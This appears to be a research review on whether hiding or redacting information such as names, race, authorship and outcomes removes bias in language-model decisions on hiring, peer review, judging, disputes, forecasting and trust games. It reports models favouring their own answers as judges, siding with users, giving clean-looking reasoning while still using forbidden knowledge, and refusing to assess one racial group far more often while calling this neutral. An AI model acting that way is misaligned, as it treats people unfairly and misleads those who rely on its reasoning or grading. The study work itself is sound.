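The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. In their second test, Tan and colleagues had models score every résumé separately and counted how often each group's résumés got the highest score for a job. Without written explanations, the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points on average across the 18 models. Chen and Xiao looked mainly at average scores, where any common difference was below 0.13 points out of 100.

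Both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose a model scores one group's résumé 85 for each of 100 jobs, and another group's résumé 85 for 93 of the jobs and 84 for the other seven. The average scores differ by only 0.07 points, but the first group gets the top score for every job and the second for 93 percent of them, a gap of seven percentage points. If the employer interviews only the top scorers, the second group misses seven of the 100 interviews. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, the difference has no effect.

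Chance alone will also produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but it would not put the same groups on top in model after model. In the head-to-head test, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 out of eight, which is strong evidence that the models were responding to something in the details.

It is less clear whether the models were responding to ethnicity. The head-to-head test compared each résumé with a shorter one that had no extra details. In gender-balanced jobs, the longer résumés won more than half the time on average for every ethnic group, with Chinese résumés winning 64.8 percent of the time and Indian résumés 58.0 percent. The models evidently favored résumés with extra details, and some details may have been more useful to them than others.

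Tan and colleagues ran a further test in which they added only a line listing languages. The Chinese version did best in all four models, although its lead over the worst-performing group ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small to 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might reasonably value Mandarin anyway. The preference could therefore reflect ethnic bias or a judgment about a useful skill. In Chen and Xiao's résumés, every applicant spoke only English, so language skills could not explain a preference.

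Their study was also less likely to detect a small bias. It used 20 basic résumés, compared with 100 in the Singapore study, and every candidate met all the mandatory requirements. Most models recommended everyone for the shortlist, so their recommendations could not differ between groups. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates minor weaknesses, which made a small preference more likely to affect the outcome. The choice of models may also have contributed. Both studies tested Qwen3-14B, and its average gap between groups in the Singapore study was 3.9 percentage points, smaller than most.

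A single experiment could settle much of this by giving both sets of résumés to the same models and comparing ethnic groups directly with each other instead of with a shorter résumé. It would vary languages separately from other details, include borderline candidates, and allow ties. Researchers would report the differences in scores and how many applicants gain or lose an interview under several realistic cut-offs. If the Singapore gap remained when all applicants listed the same languages, a preference for Mandarin as a skill could not explain it.

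### How much of a gender gap would redaction remove?

An employer deciding whether to redact names needs to know how much of the bias depends on them. Keita and colleagues provide the best basis for an estimate, because they separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic". They used 300 résumés, with some versions pairing a woman's name with descriptions usually given to men, and others the reverse. Each model estimated salaries in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training.

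| Model and role | Total gap in favor of men | Due to name, title and pronouns | Due to descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular | 0.62% | −0.41% | 1.03% |
| DeepSeek, regular | 2.50% | 1.47% | 1.03% |
| Llama, regular | 3.67% | 1.33% | 2.34% |
| Mistral, regular | 3.67% | 1.19% | 2.48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | 1.29% | −0.19% | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek, senior | 1.96% | 0.45% | 1.51% |
| Llama, senior | 3.67% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
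| Mistral, senior | 3.32% | 0.47% | 2.85% |

The share given earlier, roughly a third to three fifths, covers only the four cases where the name, title and pronouns had a statistically detectable effect. It overstates what an employer should expect from redaction, because it leaves out the four cases where the effect was small or negative. Across all eight, the average gap is about 2.6 percent, of which 0.8 points come from the name, title and pronouns. Redacting them would remove about 30 percent of the gap, reducing the average difference on an $80,000 salary from about $2,070 to $1,440.

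This estimate assumes that deleting a name has the same effect as giving everyone the same kind of name. Without "Mr." in its input, a model might rely more on "decisive" to guess the applicant's sex, and redaction would achieve less. The descriptions are also artificial, because Keita and colleagues drew them from lists that a language model had generated to fit stereotypes, and did not check them against how men and women describe themselves. If the wording of real male and female applicants differs less, the total gap would be smaller, and redacting names would remove a larger share of it.

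An employer could also delete the descriptions, and would probably lose little by dropping "empathetic". But some versions for men included phrases such as "business leader", which may fairly summarize someone's career. In that case, it is better to delete the phrase and keep the job history that supports it.

### Race in medical images

A redactor can at least find the revealing words in a résumé, but even experts may not know what to remove from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists cannot do and did not know was possible. On X-rays, the models achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

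The researchers looked for a proxy that could explain the result. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The models also did not depend on any single part of the image. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognize them as X-rays. Cropping or blurring an image enough to hide race would therefore probably destroy its medical value.

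*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) later provided part of the explanation by showing that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects the race a model predicts. Correcting for some of these differences, without using patients' race, reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in underserved patients. So some of the signal may be removable after all, although Lotter did not claim to have found all of it.

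Being able to predict race from a diagnostic model's internal representations also does not prove that race affects its diagnoses, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested diagnostic models on six collections of chest X-rays from around the world and found that the models used demographic information as a shortcut. Because the researchers could not remove race from the images, they tried training methods that discourage models from relying on it. These methods made diagnoses fairer on images like those in the training data, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. The models that were fairest at new hospitals were often the ones whose internal representations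 contained the least demographic information.

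## Does hiding the author make AI judges impartial?

An answer written by a language model can reveal which model wrote it, much as an X-ray can reveal a patient's race. This matters because developers now use language models to grade other models' answers. The grading model, or judge, may pick the better of two answers, rank a longer list or give each answer a score. Developers use these judgments to compare models, train new ones and choose among drafts, because hiring people to read so many answers would cost too much.

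An AI judge sometimes grades an answer that the same model wrote in an earlier conversation. Self-preference is the tendency to favor such an answer more than its quality deserves. If a developer ranks eight models and uses one of them as the judge, self-preference could put that model at the top.

Deleting the author's name, as many journals do in blind review, can remove only the bias that comes from the name. An AI judge could still favor writing that resembles its own, or accept a wrong answer because it made the same mistake itself.

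### Disguising the author's style

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the effect of making the text itself harder to recognize. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged its own answers against the others', without names. The researchers kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and discarded verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73 percent of its comparisons, but its answer was correct in only 66 percent.

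The most telling cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. In these cases, judges tended to favor the answers they also identified as their own in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.63. So the researchers disguised the judge's answer by having another model replace two of its words with synonyms. The judges became less likely to recognize the answer and more likely to choose the rival's correct one. When the researchers repeated this with four more models, Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8 to 33.5 percent, and the other three improved by about 3 points each.

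The edit did not seem to work by making the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality, and judges that had not written the answers changed their verdicts much less. It is less clear that the edit worked by stopping judges from recognizing their own answers. Mistral Small improved the most, even though it identified its own answers only 8.3 percent of the time before the edit and 7.1 percent afterwards.

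Changing two words helps, but trying to remove every difference in style had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge, and self-recognition and self-preference both went up.

Their explanation is that judges also favor answers they agree with. When the answers are written in the same style, they differ mainly in what they claim, and the judge has already chosen one of those claims. A teacher who wrongly believes that the answer is C will mark C as correct in anyone's handwriting. Rewording the answers cannot prevent this, because the disagreement is about the answer itself.

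Style still had some effect. In another test, the researchers paired the rival's correct choice with an explanation in the judge's style, and the judge's wrong choice with the rival's explanation. The three larger models became more likely to pick the correct choice, even though it contradicted their own. This seems to conflict with the paraphrasing result, where giving the rival's answer the judge's style made the judge less likely to choose it. Unlike the paraphrasing, the swap also removed the judge's style from the wrong answer.

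### Medical answers with the names hidden and shown

None of these experiments compared hidden names with visible ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with medical answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practicing American physicians. Each model then saw all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names, and ranked them.

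The researchers measured how much each model favored itself by taking the average rank that the seven other judges gave its answer and subtracting the rank the model gave it. Counting how often a model ranks itself first would be misleading, because its answer might really be the best. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth, a difference of 2.94 places. All eight models favored themselves, by an average of 1.22 places.

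For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with each author's name attached:

| Model | Average rank from all judges, 620 questions | Places gained from own judge, names hidden | Places gained from own judge, names shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
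| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Self-preference averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so hiding the names did not reduce it and may have slightly increased it.

The differences between judges are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges ranked them about second, so it could raise them by only about one place. Its score is close to the maximum possible, and its answers may have deserved first place. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' judgments, so they could not say which rankings were correct.

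The average of 1.22 places also slightly overstates how far the judges move their own answers up. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, so the rankings each answer gets from the other judges are slightly too low. If the judges otherwise agreed, an average of 1.22 places would mean that each judge moved its own answer up by about 1.07.

Judges may favor text that they find familiar, without identifying its author. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a larger and a smaller model from each of four families of open models. Each judge saw answers from the other model in its family and from other families, but never its own. In 9,312 comparisons without names, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges.

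The researchers also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. A judge typically gave each next piece of text about twice the probability when the answer came from its own family. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. Familiarity would explain why the preference remains when the names are hidden, although this result does not prove that familiarity caused it. Human ratings of quality, available for some of the answers, did not explain the preference.

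### Choices without a writing style

If familiar writing causes self-preference, the preference should disappear when there is no writing to recognize. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Each model picked 30 sets of 20 sentences, for 300 sets in all, from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing possible events, characters, settings and styles. The same ten models then scored every set from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had chosen it.

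Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, the researchers still found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores.

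Dropping two judges could have produced the near-zero result, so the researchers also analyzed all ten, allowing self-preference to vary by judge. They again found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges varied widely. Some may have favored their own choices while others marked them down. A developer who relies on one judge therefore can't infer from the near-zero average that it is impartial.

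The sets were not truly anonymous either. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had chosen a set 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Even so, authorship had no detectable influence on the average score.

Labels did affect scores. The researchers matched sets that a judge had scored about equally, then told the judge that each was either its own selection or another language model's. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by 0.30 points and fell by 0.34, respectively. In a further experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

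These labels had the opposite effect from the names in the medical study, possibly because they explicitly identified the work as the judge's own. A judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not recognize the name as its own. Names also carry reputations that can affect scores. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text.

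A filename can change the grade an AI judge gives. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three recent models four documents that Popov had written without AI, under names such as "Document_from_Claude.md". The labels typically changed the average grade by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, with no consistent preference for the judge's own model family. Some effects on individual documents were larger. Compared with labels naming its rivals, the "Claude" label raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's grade for an economics exam answer by 0.75 points and lowered its grade for a book excerpt by 0.56. A developer could prevent this by removing the filename, but couldn't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every grade, because the label raises some grades and lowers others.

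### How much of this is really self-preference?

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may just be bad at that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many studies mistake this weakness for self-preference. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, its mistake has nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

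They applied this control to 37,448 comparisons, repeating the methods of four earlier studies. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. In 44 percent of the experiments, judges showed no bias toward their own answers or were biased against them.

The correction matters a lot on Mahbub and Feng's reading questions. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.3 percent of the vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 28.8 percent, so only the difference of 6.5 points depended on authorship. For two smaller judges, the difference was negative. Of the three models in which Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues tested only Scout as a judge on these questions, not DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick.

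The criticism therefore weakens their estimate of the size of the problem more than it weakens their synonym experiment. The experiment compared verdicts on the same answers before and after a small edit, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the change. The criticism also fits their explanation of the paraphrasing result. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will tend to accept it from any author, which is poor judgment rather than favoritism toward itself.

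The distinction may matter little to someone running a benchmark. A judge that accepts mistakes it would make itself, regardless of which model wrote the answer, still gives undeserved wins to models that make the same mistakes. Hiding the author can't fix this, but using a judge that has the correct answers can.

This objection applies less to the medical results, because Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges rank the same answer and did not focus on questions that the judge got wrong. But they had no equivalent control. A model that favors detailed citations will probably write answers full of them and rank such answers highly, even when other models wrote them. That would look like self-preference in the study's measure.

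The objection does not apply to the label experiments, which changed only the label on the same work. It also does not show that self-preference is always negligible. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the larger models kept a substantial bias after the correction, including 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

### When hiding the label is enough

These experiments suggest that hiding the label is enough when nothing else about the author affects the grade. It doesn't matter if other clues could still reveal the author, as with the story ingredients, as long as the judge doesn't respond to them. Hiding the label wasn't enough for the medical answers, because each judge favored something in its own answers that remained after the names were removed.

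The type of task alone does not determine whether the condition holds. Summaries have a writing style, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that a judge scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the panel's consensus. The experiment tested only one judge this way and could have missed a small effect.

A developer can check whether a judge still favors its own answers by having several unrelated models grade the same unlabeled answers. If one judge consistently rates its own answers higher than the others do, it is safer to replace that judge. Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model not judge comparisons that include its own answers, and Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that related models should not judge them either.

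### Author prestige in peer review

AI-assisted peer review is a useful test of this condition because the AI judge usually didn't write the paper. If an AI reviewer favors famous universities, deleting the authors' names and affiliations should remove that bias unless the rest of the paper reveals them.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten published papers. They attributed each paper to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities. As editor, the model gave papers attributed to the less prestigious universities quality scores about 1 percent lower. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting them 0.5 percentage points more often.

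Showing any author at all seemed to matter more. It lowered the share of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points compared with blinded papers. This question had only 500 blinded responses, so chance could easily account for a point or so of the difference. If the effect is real, a journal that blinds only some of its submissions would put the blinded ones at a disadvantage.

The size of the prestige effect depends on the model and the wording. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that telling an AI referee that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised its score by 0.25 points, while saying it came from a "lesser-known institution" lowered the score by more than four times as much. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found almost no effect in two open models that reviewed 165 conference submissions. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores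 of 7.43 to blinded papers, 7.44 to papers from prestigious institutions and 7.38 to those from obscure ones.

That result is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks. When the blinded papers had no figures, both models gave every group, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Models that score good and bad papers almost the same may also score famous and unknown authors almost the same.

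Deleting authors' names may not hide who they are. GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study, although it had no internet access and the papers had appeared after its training data ended. Earlier drafts and news coverage had put the titles and authors into that data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized the papers.

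A model can sometimes identify who wrote an unfamiliar paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B only the title and abstract of papers published after its training. It picked the true author from five experts in the field 42 percent of the time. Human researchers were right 11 percent of the time, but guessing would give 20 percent, so the comparison probably exaggerates the model's advantage. A real reviewer would also have to choose from far more than five possible authors.

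Neither study tested whether a model that recognizes the author gives the paper a different score. Researchers could find out by having a model review blinded papers it recognizes, then altering the titles and abstracts and asking for a new review. They would make similar changes to papers the model had not recognized, to check whether the alterations alone changed the score.

Hiding names also leaves the writing style unchanged. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), earlier research found that AI reviewers rate papers written by language models higher than those written by people. An author who has a model rewrite a paper could therefore gain an advantage that blind review would not remove.

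## Can a model ignore what it has been told to ignore?

A journal can delete an author's name, but an AI reviewer still has to read the author's prose. If the journal wants the reviewer to disregard writing style, the easiest form of learned suppression is an instruction in the prompt, because it requires no training and no access to the model's internals.

Telling a model to ignore information may not work. Jurors have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence, and Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias stopped working once their hiring prompts described a real company. With a language model, though, researchers can measure the failure directly by deleting the information, asking the model again, and comparing the two answers.

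### Comparing answers with and without the information

Christian and Mazor made this comparison for 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. A yes always favored the person the decision was about. They wrote eight versions of each case, one for every combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520. The versions differed only in the words for race and gender and the grammar that depends on them. A ninth version of each case mentioned neither race nor gender, and the model's reply to it was the blind answer.

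They scored each answer in logits, using the formula

ln(P(Yes) / P(No)).

A score of 0 means Yes and No are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of Yes by about 2.7. With no special instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 logits. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by 47, enough to turn a 50 percent chance of Yes into 98 percent.

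The researchers then tried several ways of telling the models to disregard race and gender:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B, distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1, distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version, after reading the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

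Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The question that asked for the blind answer most directly did worst.

These distances do not measure how many decisions changed. A shift that raises the chance of Yes from 50 percent to 98 percent would also raise it from 99 percent to 99.98 percent, and in that second case the applicant would get the loan either way. The figures for GPT-4.1 are approximate when the model was very confident, because OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely continuations and the less likely answer was sometimes not among them.

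Some of the added distance may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from race or gender. A model asked what it would have decided might lean toward Yes even if the case never mentioned race or gender. Adding the same instruction to the blind versions would show how much of the distance comes from the wording.

### Less group bias, worse individual answers

The same instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups, although both models still favored Black people under the first three instructions. This is consistent with the table because group bias can fall while distance from the blind answer rises.

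Suppose a model's blind answer to a loan application scores 0. When the application mentions gender, the model scores 1 for a man and 3 for a woman, so the gap between them is 2 and the average distance from the blind answer is also 2. When told to ignore gender, the model scores 4 for both. This closes the gap but doubles the average distance to 4, and the model now answers Yes 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when it doesn't know the applicant's gender.

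In the experiment, both models became more favorable to everyone on average when told to ignore race and gender. An employer could correct a uniform shift by requiring a higher score for a Yes. But some shifts varied from case to case, which is harder to correct. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally scored men 0.67 logits above women. When asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender, it scored men 1.95 logits below women.

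The last instruction in the table should have been the easiest to follow, because the conversation contained a correctly redacted version of the case, presented as the model's own work. The researchers told the model to consider only that text. Group bias was no longer detectable, but the models still did not answer as if they had seen only the redacted version. GPT-4.1 ended up 7.25 logits from its blind answers, leaning toward Yes, while Qwen leaned toward No.

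People who feign ignorance make a similar mistake. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) found traces of overacting in the decisions of people pretending not to know something, although others could not tell they were pretending.

### Taking the user's side

A user's identity can also bias a model's answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or take the user's side. To measure it, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, with an account from each party. Every prompt included both accounts in full. Only the labels and order changed, so the same roommate was the user in one prompt and the other party in another.

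GPT-4.1's support for a party was 9.34 logits higher on average when that party was the user. If that difference were centered on 0, the model would side with the same roommate 99 percent of the time when that roommate was the user and 1 percent of the time otherwise. Qwen's average difference was 16.10 logits.

Instructions barely reduced Qwen's bias, and its difference stayed above 11 logits. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a smaller but significant bias in the user's favor. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, with a difference of −5.94 logits. By the same arithmetic, the model would side with a roommate about 5 percent of the time when that roommate was the user, and 95 percent otherwise.

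A user who got this answer could not tell that the instruction had caused it. Like the jurors who discount prejudicial evidence too heavily, the model had no access to the answer it would have given without the forbidden information, so it could only try to correct for a bias of unknown size.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, had more success by changing the user's message. It phrased the same content as a question, a statement, a belief and a conviction. Three models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions. The other phrasings raised the sycophancy score by 24 percentage points, and convictions produced the most sycophancy.

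The researchers then turned users' statements into questions before the model answered. This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on the question. This is a form of input removal, because the answering model receives the topic without the user's stated belief. The answers became less agreeable, but the test does not show that they became more accurate, because the topics had no clear correct answer and language models graded the responses.

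### What a fresh copy adds

Christian and Mazor's remedy was to let a model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4.1 often failed to call the copy when told to ignore race and gender. It did so in 35 percent of cases when asked what it would have decided without knowing them, and almost never when told not to discriminate.

To find out how well the method works when the redaction is correct, the researchers put the call and the copy's reply into the conversation themselves. They then measured whether the model followed the reply. Suppose the copy says Yes 70 percent of the time, and the first model says Yes in 95 percent of cases after a Yes and in 10 percent after a No. Its overall chance of saying Yes is

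0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5 percent,

which is very close to the blind answer.

Both models usually followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, whichever instruction accompanied the copy, and showed no significant bias for or against any race or gender. An employer could get the same benefit more reliably by having ordinary software call the copy every time. Each call adds a request to the model and slows the answer.

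The copy's version of each dispute identified the parties only by random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it did not. Qwen showed a similar difference. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer and departed from it in the user's favor.

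The evidence for a preference is good, but the data don't establish that the model acted "knowingly." GPT-4.1 also rejected 17 percent of the verdicts that would have helped the user, so favoritism cannot explain most of its overrides. It may have reached a different view of the dispute. The method does record every override, so an auditor can count and compare them, whereas a model that follows an instruction silently leaves no such record.

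A fresh copy has the same weights as the original, however. If the forbidden information is in the weights, the copy has it too.

### Forecasting as if the outcome were unknown

This problem arises whenever researchers test a model's forecasting skill on past events. Waiting for new events takes months or years, so researchers can instead ask about an old election and tell the model to use only what people knew beforehand. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model given such an instruction forecasts as it would if it really didn't know the outcome.

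The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data end. The answers to the other 276 became known after the latest cutoff, so no model could have learned them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

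They graded the forecasts with the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between the two sets overall. It closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contain far more about elections and wars than about business.

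In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Its reasoning cited ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which it had been told to ignore. On a comparable question, it had to predict whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, after its cutoff. It estimated a 67 percent chance based on the usual rate of signings, but no country signed.

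Such obvious slips were rare. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for references to later events, and people who checked a sample of 36 agreed with it 94 percent of the time. The researchers also compared three reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length, with the other six:

| Measure, with the date instruction | Reasoning models | Other models |
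|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning free of later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Gap in Brier score, answer only | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap in Brier score, with written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |

The reasoning models' explanations were only slightly cleaner. More importantly, nearly all the explanations in both groups looked clean, yet a substantial gap remained. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether it used what it was told to ignore.

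Li and colleagues suggest that training teaches reasoning models to build acceptable arguments for answers they already remember. They did not test this, and with only three models in the group, the larger gap could also mean that these models remember more.

### Were the later questions just harder?

The gap would prove nothing if the questions about later events were harder to forecast. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about events in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so only DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data continued to around the end of the year, could have learned the answers.

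DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions, better than GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so its advantage appeared only where it could have remembered the outcome. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, which a general rise in question difficulty would not explain.

As another check, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one in the first two weeks after each question opened. The later questions were slightly harder, but the difference of 0.011 is about a sixth of the gap that remained in the six ordinary models.

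Li and colleagues recommend testing models only on events after their cutoffs, the approach taken in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). *DatedGPT* (2026) instead trains models only on text up to a chosen year.

### Ignoring the person along with the attribute

A model can also follow an instruction to ignore someone's race by ignoring the person. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found this in a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue.

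The model sees a chip and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant then reports the color of a second chip from the same urn, and the model rates how reliable the report is. A rating of 1 means the report is certainly true, and 0.5 means it is as likely to be false as true, so it gives no information about the urn. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the researchers did not tell the models that. They changed only the description of the participant, such as "a Black male professor".

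Models often gave trust scores of exactly 0.5 but almost never gave scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so Arnold and colleagues treat 0.5 as a refusal to assess the participant rather than as strong distrust. The racial difference in refusals was widest in GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort, which declined to assess 46 percent of Black participants and 9 percent of white ones. Among the participants it did assess, its trust scores were slightly higher for Black participants (0.85) than for white ones (0.81).

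An audit that left out the refusals would conclude that the model favored Black participants. Including them reverses the result:

- Black participants: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69
- white participants: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

The researchers then told Luna, running at low reasoning effort, to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other. It refused to assess between 63 and 93 percent of each group, including participants with no description at all. A warning that reports are not always accurate also backfired, raising refusals from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for white participants.

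Many of Luna's explanations cited the lack of a track record for the participant. Having no information about a stranger is a defensible reason to refuse, but it applies equally to everyone in the game, so it cannot justify refusing one group five times as often as another. The equivalent in hiring would be a model that leaves some candidates unrated and describes this as impartial.

Not every model showed this pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra declined white participants somewhat more often than Black ones. Claude Opus 5 never declined in 1,320 sessions, but it gave Black participants slightly more trust, by 0.03 to 0.05 on average.

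Giving the models evidence worked better than instructing them. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored each stated reliability and then revealed whether the report had been true. After twelve rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of five model setups. Scoring without revealing the truth made Luna refuse almost everyone. Few employers could give a model this evidence, because they rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

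### Keeping a secret is different from ignoring it

Companies often put confidential details in a model's prompt and tell it not to reveal them. That instruction is about disclosure (whether the output reveals the information), while an instruction to ignore race is about influence (whether the information changes the output). A model can avoid disclosing information and still be influenced by it. Karvonen and Marks's hiring models never mentioned race, but they made different decisions depending on the applicant's name.

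In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. To measure subtler traces, Holtzman and West showed a model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time.

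| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The secret still affected the stories, even where the figures in the last column are low. Most models avoided the word so carefully that the reader usually picked the wrong story. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and driving at 90 miles an hour. A reader who is right only 8.8 percent of the time, but who knew about the instruction, could be right 91.2 percent of the time by reversing every choice.

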